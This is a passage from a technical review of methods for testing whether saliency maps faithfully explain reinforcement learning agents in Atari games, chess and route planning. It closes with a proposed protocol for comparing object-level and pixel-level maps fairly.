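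The results for Riverraid, where the player flies along a river, suggest that this does happen. On the normal river, hiding the banks did no harm, and Blüml and colleagues think the masked agents learned the river's course by playing. When the layout changed, both masked agents lost about two thirds of their score, while the agent with complete frames lost 15%. That agent probably steers partly by the banks. If so, a faithful map has to highlight part of the background, and an object map will miss that part unless the object finder treats the banks as objects.

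In Pong, all the agents won by the maximum of 21 points. Blüml and colleagues then made the opponent stop moving whenever the ball was heading towards the agent. The agent with complete frames lost on average, apparently because it had learned to position its paddle based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. A faithful map of this agent should highlight the opponent's paddle. If the reference counts only the ball and the agent's own paddle as relevant, this correct map would get a low score.

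### Chess pieces marked by experts

A more specific reference is a list of the objects that matter in a particular position, such as the pieces experts marked in Puri and colleagues' chess puzzles. SARFA picked out the marked pieces better than either the object score or the score of Greydanus and colleagues. Unlike the share of saliency on objects, this test can distinguish between two object-level methods, because the experts' marks separate important pieces from unimportant ones.

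Huber and colleagues' objection to checking maps against human reasoning applies here, because a chess program can choose the same move as an expert for a different reason. It might reject the main alternative because of a pawn that none of the experts considered. A map that scored this pawn highly would be faithful, but the test would count the score as an error.

The reference also suits SARFA better than the object score, because the experts marked pieces that matter for the move, which is what SARFA tries to explain. In the earlier trap example, the object score would lose points for ranking the white queen highly, even though it correctly measured the queen's effect on the Q-value.

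### Turning a claim into an experiment

Changing the game means that experts do not need to know how the agent reasons. Atrey and colleagues developed this approach after searching 90 papers for claims based on saliency maps of agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Two of those three relied on object-based maps. One concerned a MsPacman agent that seemed to have memorised positions. The researchers placed an extra pellet next to a path from the agent's training, and the agent continued along the path without collecting it.

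Atrey and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Write the claim in a fixed form: object X is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise R, which leads to behaviour B.
2. Change X in the game's state in a way that should leave R intact. For example, a gap in a wall is still a gap after the whole wall moves sideways.
3. Let the game draw the new frames, and make new maps from them.
4. Measure the average saliency in a box around X and check whether it changes as the claim predicts.

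Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a program set the position of each object. Because the game draws the altered screen, the agent receives a proper game frame, without the blurred spots or black patches that most perturbation methods add. The change must also leave other important parts of the game alone. They call a change "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters one of these, as moving the player's figure usually does.

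Atrey and colleagues trained agents for Breakout and Amidar with A2C, which learns action preferences and a state value but no Q-values. They describe saliency as the change in the network's raw preferences, so their object maps differ somewhat from those of Li and colleagues.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Breakout players can score quickly by knocking a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind the wall. In one frame, a blur-based saliency map highlighted such a tunnel, which seemed to support a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels.

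If the agent recognises tunnels in general, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. They concluded that saliency depended on location and not simply on the presence of a tunnel.

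This counts against the general claim about tunnels, but not necessarily against the map. The agent may have learned to use a tunnel only where it usually digs one, in which case a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. Testing this would require measuring whether the agent still sends the ball towards the shifted tunnel, but the published result covers only saliency.

### The score display in Amidar

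In Amidar, which resembles MsPacman, the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's figure, so Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the agent uses the score to guide its route. They changed only the displayed number, in four ways, and recorded the first 1,000 time steps of each game, averaging over 50 samples.

For each time step, they calculated how far the agent's reward and the display's saliency differed from those in the original game. The table gives the correlation between the two differences.

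| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur-based maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 |

With gradient maps, the correlations were 0.281 for the random score, 0.286 for the fixed one and 0.261 for the countdown. Object maps therefore correlated more strongly with the agent's performance than blur-based maps did, but less strongly than gradient maps in these three conditions. All the correlations are weak. The correlation of 0.274, for example, means that the change in saliency accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the change in reward.

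In their text, Atrey and colleagues call the correlations for object maps insignificant in all but one case, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neither description is very informative, because the p-values appear to treat the 1,000 time steps as independent measurements, although each step closely resembles the one before. They also set the saliency to zero and froze the reward after an agent died, so an early death changes both at once and could produce a correlation by itself.

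Every change to the display altered the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early. The display's saliency over time stayed nearly the same as before. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, which is right in the sense that nobody could have predicted the loss of reward from the change in saliency.

But the experiment also supports the maps in one respect, because they marked the score display as important and tampering with it harmed the agent's play. The display's saliency could have remained high because the agent still relied on the score after it became misleading. The result is even compatible with the claim that the agent uses the score to navigate, since a false score should then misdirect it.

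### The distance of Amidar's enemies

Enemies near the player looked more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to detect and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency, which should be negative if nearby enemies are more salient.

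| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur-based maps, ordinary play | Blur-based maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The value of −0.298 for object maps is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its p-value is 0.35 and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would be highly significant. If so, the object maps show a clear relationship only for enemies 3 and 4, in opposite directions.

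Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for any of the three kinds of map, but their own figures for blur-based maps in ordinary play show a weak correlation in the expected direction for all five enemies. That correlation almost disappears when the experimenters move the enemies. Something else may have produced it, such as the part of the maze where close encounters tend to happen. Atrey and colleagues report that gradient maps did worst in the experiment with moved enemies.

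The lack of an effect is less certain than it looks. Judging by the p-values, most enemies had only 100 to 150 measurements after being moved, and a true correlation of −0.2 could easily go undetected in a sample that small. Distance may also be a poor measure of danger, because an enemy two corridors away can be close in a straight line but unable to reach the player soon. And the experiment does not test the claim about avoiding enemies, since it compares saliency with distance rather than with whether the agent turned away.

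None of the case studies shows an advantage for object maps. They were in the middle for the score display, and they showed less sign of the expected relationship with distance than the blur-based maps did. But these results come from two games and one training method, and the experiments test people's conclusions from the maps more directly than the maps' rankings.

### Later tests that measured behaviour

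More recent work has modified the game and measured the behaviour of many agents in it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports on ten Breakout agents trained with each of four algorithms. At the end of training, LRP assigned the bricks about 60% of the relevance for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20% for A2C and PPO.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. Agents of the first two kinds lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the other two kinds played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and part of the wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, did not measurably affect any of the agents. The first two kinds therefore probably did not fail merely because something on the screen looked different.

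The size of the replay memory, which stores past moves for a DQN to learn from again, also affected both results. DQNs with a small memory put less relevance on the bricks and coped better with the new colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) describes a Pong test in which two balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Across 100 trials, agents tended to hit the ball that LRP had marked as more relevant.

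This is less impressive than it sounds, because the three groups of agents learned from different rewards. Anyone who knew that one group earned points for hitting the second ball could have predicted that group's preference without a map. The agents that earned nothing for hitting the second ball are more informative, because LRP still gave that ball some relevance and they still sometimes went for it.

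The later study repeated the comparisons with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur-based maps. All of them showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks, and all gave the same preferences between the two balls. A method can therefore put most of its saliency on the background and still correctly show which object an agent relies on more. But the tests can't rank the four methods, because they all pass, and the comparisons did not include object-level saliency.

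### Taking people out of the hypothesis

A person still has to form the hypothesis in these experiments, by noticing a tunnel on a map and guessing what the agent might be doing with it. Two people could derive different claims from the same map, and if a claim fails, the guess may be wrong rather than the map.

A simpler kind of hypothesis needs no guess. If a map ranks one object above another, changing the first should affect the agent more than changing the second. A program could test this for every object in a frame:

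1. Read the list of objects from the game's memory.
2. Make the same kind of change to each in turn, such as removing it or moving it a few pixels.
3. Replay the most recent frames with the change in place, so that all four frames in the agent's input agree.
4. Record how much the agent's preference for its original action changes, or let the game continue and record the reward.
5. Compare the ranking of these effects with the ranking in the map.

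Much of the software for this test already exists. Blüml and colleagues used OCAtari to extract objects from Atari games and HackAtari to make their altered games. Unlike in an ordinary deletion test, the game would redraw the screen, and it could move or recolour an object as well as remove it. Someone would still have to choose which kinds of change to make and how to measure behaviour. The kind of change matters because a map based on removing bricks may not predict what happens when the bricks change colour.

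Automation would show which objects affect the agent, but not why. A list of objects would not include tunnels, for example, because a tunnel is made up of missing bricks. A person or another program would have to propose the concept of a tunnel before anyone could test the claim that an agent aims at tunnels.

Atrey and colleagues suggest first checking whether saliency and the proposed cause are correlated in ordinary play, which can rule out some hypotheses with little effort. They also warn that repeated changes would not work well with recurrent agents, which carry information from one step to the next. Such an agent could still be reacting to an earlier change when the next one is made. Restoring both the game and the agent's memory to a saved state before each change could avoid this.

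## How can maps of objects and maps of pixels be compared fairly?

In Sundar's 2018 deletion test, a map of objects beat four maps of pixels and regions. This ranking could be misleading because the score is unreliable, or because the test treats objects and pixels differently. Most research on reliability concerns image classifiers, and nobody seems to have applied it to object saliency.

### How reliable is a fidelity score?

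In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined whether different ways of scoring saliency maps agree. They trained one network to sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes. For each of 10,000 images, they made four maps with different saliency methods and a fifth with an edge detector as a baseline.

They scored each map in three ways. The first was AOPC, with the highest-ranked pixels removed first. The second was AOPC with the lowest-ranked pixels removed first, where a good map should produce only a small fall in the output. For the third, faithfulness, they altered 100 pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's saliency with its effect on the output. They computed all three with two fills, the dataset's average colour and random colours.

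To measure agreement, they ranked the methods separately for each image and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for how well different raters agree:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Suppose there are two methods and one ranks higher on 80% of the images. The rankings from two randomly chosen images then differ 32% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36.

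The table gives alpha for the four saliency methods without the edge detector. The AOPC values are for 100 removed pixels, about a tenth of the image.

| Score | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, highest-ranked first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, lowest-ranked first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, with the edge detector included. The edge detector raised agreement because its rank was more consistent than those of the real methods.

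Which method scored best also depended on the settings. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the image scored best if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP scored best if random colours did. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the order reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a propagation method, then scored best, and the gradient multiplied by the image scored worst.

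Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it, so a map that highlights edges scores badly when its highest-ranked pixels are removed first. The second is that SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the image produce negative scores, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels first removes the evidence against the class. These two methods did worse than a random order overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was less certain. Object saliency also has negative scores, and a test that removes its lowest-ranked objects first would begin with the most threatening ghost.

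For SHAP, the two versions of AOPC had a correlation of 0.77 across images. If both measured fidelity, the correlation should be negative, because a good map scores high on one and low on the other. The positive correlation probably means that some images are easy to disrupt whichever pixels are removed. Tomsett and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but if it is right, methods should always be compared on the same frames.

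An average score can be useful even when alpha is low. A method that beats another on 60% of the images has an alpha of only 0.04, but over 10,000 images its lead would be clear. The average shows which method does better overall, though not which map to trust for a particular image. Sundar's average is weaker evidence because it comes from one episode of similar frames.

Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. In later work on classifiers, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also describes conflicting rankings from different evaluation strategies, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing the classifier's training to make the rankings more consistent.

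### An agent whose input is already a list of objects

Some agents receive separate objects instead of an image, so objects don't have to be compared with pixels. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied six policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. Each customer is one node in the input, with features such as demand and a time window for delivery. At every step, the policy chooses where to go next.

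Afifi doesn't name the training algorithm. The paper describes a reward and mentions the interface of RL4CO, a reinforcement learning benchmark for problems of this kind, so the policies were probably trained with reinforcement learning. Three of them could choose only customers that satisfied every constraint, such as the vehicle's capacity. The other three could break constraints during training but lost reward when they did.

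Afifi scored the features with three attribution methods: the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. Afifi then added up the absolute scores of each customer's features and masked the customers with the highest totals.

Masking the top customer changed about 47% to 52% of decisions, depending on the policy. Masking the top five customers instead added at most five percentage points. The choice of attribution method made almost no difference, since the three methods' averages over all policies were within two percentage points of each other.

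But the methods highlighted different features. For the two policies with the simplest network design, the gradient put about 60% of its total score on capacity and demand, while integrated gradients put more than 40% on time windows. Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can lead to different explanations of the same decision. However, the test masked whole customers, so it couldn't check how the methods divided scores among the features within each customer. Masking one kind of feature at a time might have shown that one method was more accurate. Similarly, an object-level test can't show which part of a ghost affects the agent.

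Afifi also repeated the masking on policies with random weights:

| Network design | Decisions changed, trained | Decisions changed, random weights | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 47% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% | 4.2 |
| Graph network with specialised subnetworks | 47% | 14% | 3.5 |

This test measures whether masking the top customer affects a trained policy more than an untrained one, whereas the weight randomisation test on Atari agents compares the maps themselves. Masking affected the trained policy more in all three designs, but the difference was smallest for the attention network. Afifi infers that part of that network's saliency comes from its design instead of its training.

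The paper doesn't report a control with randomly chosen customers, which would also have been useful. The top-scoring customer may often be the one the policy is about to visit, so masking that customer could change the decision even if the rest of the map were wrong. The player's own figure could cause the same problem in MsPacman.

Afifi compared gradient scores from four separately trained copies of each policy. Any two copies gave the same customer the highest score only about half the time. Afifi attributes this to close decisions and to many customers with similar scores. The copies also agreed only about half the time on the best alternative to the chosen action, so some of the disagreement over customers may reflect real differences between the policies. A comparison of saliency methods that uses only one trained agent can't show whether its ranking of the methods would hold for another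 copy of that agent.

### What a pixel test does to an object map

An object map gives every pixel of an object the same score, so the order in which a test removes those pixels is arbitrary. In Sundar's test, this order affected how much of the frame disappeared, because each step replaced a 9 by 9 square. The order would hardly matter if each step removed only one pixel.

Suppose the software breaks ties by reading from left to right, and the first ten pixels lie side by side along the top of a ghost. Their 9 by 9 squares overlap, so together they cover 18 × 9 = 162 pixels, or 2.3% of an 84 by 84 frame. If the ten highest-ranked pixels of a gradient map lie far apart, their squares cover 810 pixels, or 11.5% of the frame. That is five times the area after the same number of steps.

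Breaking the ties at random would help only a little. If the ghost is 10 pixels wide and 6 high, the squares around all 60 of its pixels cover 18 × 14 = 252 pixels. The test would use 60 steps on that small area, mostly re-randomizing pixels it had already randomized.

We can't tell which methods the overlap helped in 2018 because we don't know how much of the frame was lost with each map. Overlap may have counted against object saliency, which would make its lead more impressive than it looks. But damaging more of the frame doesn't always lower the chosen action's share, and the gradient maps' scores were below zero in the middle of the test.

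The squares also make it harder to distinguish between objects. A ball of 2 by 2 pixels covers only 4 pixels, but the square around one of them removes 81. A map that highlights the empty space beside the ball would therefore do almost as well as one that highlights the ball.

Samek and colleagues used a fixed grid to avoid overlap, but a grid can split an object across cells or put two objects in one cell. It also doesn't solve the problem of size.

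Suppose removing a 4-pixel ball lowers the output by 0.3 and removing a 400-pixel wall lowers it by 0.4. Object saliency correctly ranks the wall first. The table gives the average fall in the output for both orders, wall first and ball first, when each step removes a whole object and when each step removes one pixel. The assumptions are that the two effects add up and that each grows in proportion to the number of the object's pixels removed.

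| Order | One object per step | One pixel per step |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, then ball | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Ball, then wall | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The wall has the larger total effect, but its effect per pixel is only 0.001, compared with 0.075 for the ball. A test that allows only a fixed number of pixels therefore penalises a correct ranking of objects by total effect. The object map could be competitive in such a test if the experimenter divided each object's score by its area, which would put the ball first.

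A test that removes whole objects has the opposite bias. If it fills in removed objects the same way and measures the same output as the method that made the object map, no other map can beat the object map on the first removal.

### Removing segments instead of squares

*IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) comes close to a compromise for image classifiers because it evaluates pixel maps in units larger than a pixel. It divides the image into segments of similar pixels, averages the absolute saliency scores within each segment, and removes the segments from highest to lowest average. The score is the area over the curve of the classifier's output as segments are removed, with the output divided by its value for the complete image.

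*Relational Local Explanations* (2022) uses this test because a single pixel has little influence, so grouping pixels makes the comparison fairer. But the choice of unit can also change which method scores best. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that a method that finds a few very sensitive pixels may score well when the test removes pixels and badly when it removes segments, while a method that finds the right regions may do the reverse.

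Rieger and Hansen used 40 photographs and a paired t-test to check how clearly each test distinguished a gradient map from a random order. A larger t means a clearer difference.

| Test | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Segments, average colour | 5.44 | 0.0000036 |
| Squares of random pixels | 2.77 | 0.009 |
| Single pixels, average colour | 2.10 | 0.043 |
| Single pixels, black | 1.92 | 0.062 |
| Segments, black | 1.58 | 0.122 |

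Rieger and Hansen write that all the p-values are below 0.05, but the p-values for the two tests with black fill are above it. Segments gave the clearest result when the fill was the average colour and the least clear when it was black, so their advantage depended on the fill.

Their experiment with a classifier for skin diseases also shows why a random order isn't a strong enough baseline. Random segments scored 19.2, and every real method did better. But an edge detector scored 30.3, higher than LIME (23.2), the plain gradient (25.7) and integrated gradients (29.2). So a map made without the network can easily beat a random order if it highlights the right sort of region. An object map has this advantage from the start because the finder has already excluded the background.

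### A fairer version of the 2018 test

No publication appears to propose a complete protocol for comparing object maps with pixel maps. The protocol below combines published ideas with controls inferred from the problems above.

| Control | Rival explanation of the 2018 result that it would exclude | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove equal areas | The maps lost different amounts of the frame | Samek and colleagues, who used equal squares without overlap |
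| Pool pixel scores by object | The pixel maps lost only because their scores were scattered | Rieger and Hansen, for segments |
| Order object pixels at random | Any map that ignored the background would have won | None found |
| Shuffle the object scores | The outlines produced the lead, not the scores | None found |
| Use several fills | The result depended on squares of random pixels | Tomsett and colleagues |
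| Play many episodes and report intervals | The lead was due to chance | Tomsett and colleagues, for images |
| Add a patch map with the same formula | Object saliency won only because it deletes things | None found |

To compare the maps at equal areas, the test should remove only the selected pixels, without the squares around them, and plot the output against the area removed instead of the number of steps. The order of tied pixels then matters only while an object is partly removed. A second curve, with one object removed per step, would show whether object size changes the ranking of the maps.

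To compare a map of pixels with a map of objects, the experimenter has to either add up or average the pixel scores in each object. The choice can change which object ranks higher. If a wall's 400 pixels average 0.01 and a ball's four pixels average 0.5, the ball has the higher average, but the wall has the higher total, at 4 to the ball's 2. An object score describes the effect of the whole object, so the total is the fair equivalent. If the test counts area, both the object score and the pixel total should be divided by the object's size.

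A gradient needs one more adjustment, because it gives the effect of a tiny change in brightness. For an object o, the sum

Σᵢ (∂Q/∂sᵢ)(sᵢ − fᵢ)

estimates the fall in the Q-value that object saliency measures directly. Here i runs over the object's pixels, sᵢ is a pixel's brightness and fᵢ is the brightness of the fill. If this pooled map did as well as the object map, Sundar's gradient maps probably lost because they scattered their scores. If it still did badly, the slopes themselves would be a poor guide to the effect of removal.

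Pooling puts pixel maps at a disadvantage in games where the background matters, such as Riverraid with its river banks. The experimenter should therefore also test the original pixel maps and allow the removal of background pixels, up to the same total area.

**Random order within objects.** Suppose objects cover 5% of the frame and the test removes 1% of the frame, about 70 pixels. A random order over the whole frame removes three or four object pixels, while a random order within the objects removes 70, which is 20 times as much object area, without using the network. The closest precedent for ordering pixels this way, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), found that the distribution of the masked pixels strongly affects a classifier's output, and adjusted its random masks to make the comparison fairer.

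The **shuffled-scores** control keeps the objects' outlines but assigns the scores to them at random, so it tests the ranking alone. Suppose three objects of equal size lower the output by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, and their effects are additive. Removing them in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.28, while random orders average 0.21. Finding the objects would then account for three quarters of the score, and ranking them for only a quarter.

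*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* showed that maps do best when the test uses the same fill that was used to make them, so each map should be tested with several other fills. The outline of a removed object can also be a problem. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), hiding superpixels in photographs affected the classifier less than hiding random regions did, probably because the objects' shapes remained visible. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight simple fills with LIME on a picture of a band-aid, and LIME never ranked the band-aid as the most important region.

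Filling a ghost in a game frame with random pixels leaves a ghost-shaped patch of noise, so its outline is still visible. One fill should therefore be the background colour, and another could cover a slightly enlarged outline. Where possible, the game could redraw the frame without the object. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does something similar for classifiers, using artificial images of birds from which individual parts can be removed.

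Using several fills also makes it harder to pick one just because it gives the desired result. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to an evaluation's settings can greatly affect its outcome, and recommends ranking methods across many settings.

Because neighbouring frames are similar, the experimenter should average each method's score within an episode and then compare the methods episode by episode. If the difference between two methods' scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 across episodes, 30 episodes give a 95% interval of about 0.02 on either side of the average difference. The episodes need different starting conditions, because a deterministic agent might otherwise play the same game 30 times. The test should also include several separately trained copies of the agent.

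A fair comparison could delete patches that match the objects' average area and score them by the same subtraction of Q-values, so that the two maps differ only in whether they use patches or objects. If the patch map did as well as the object map, there would be little reason to prefer objects on grounds of fidelity. If the object map did better on fills that neither method had used, the most likely reason would be its use of objects.

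The protocol would take less than four hours to run for one agent, not counting the time to make the maps. With 100 frames from each of 30 episodes, three fills, 20 steps per curve, six maps and 20 repetitions of each random control, it needs about 8.3 million runs of the network. Each run takes about 1.6 milliseconds, as estimated from the 2022 benchmark's timings.
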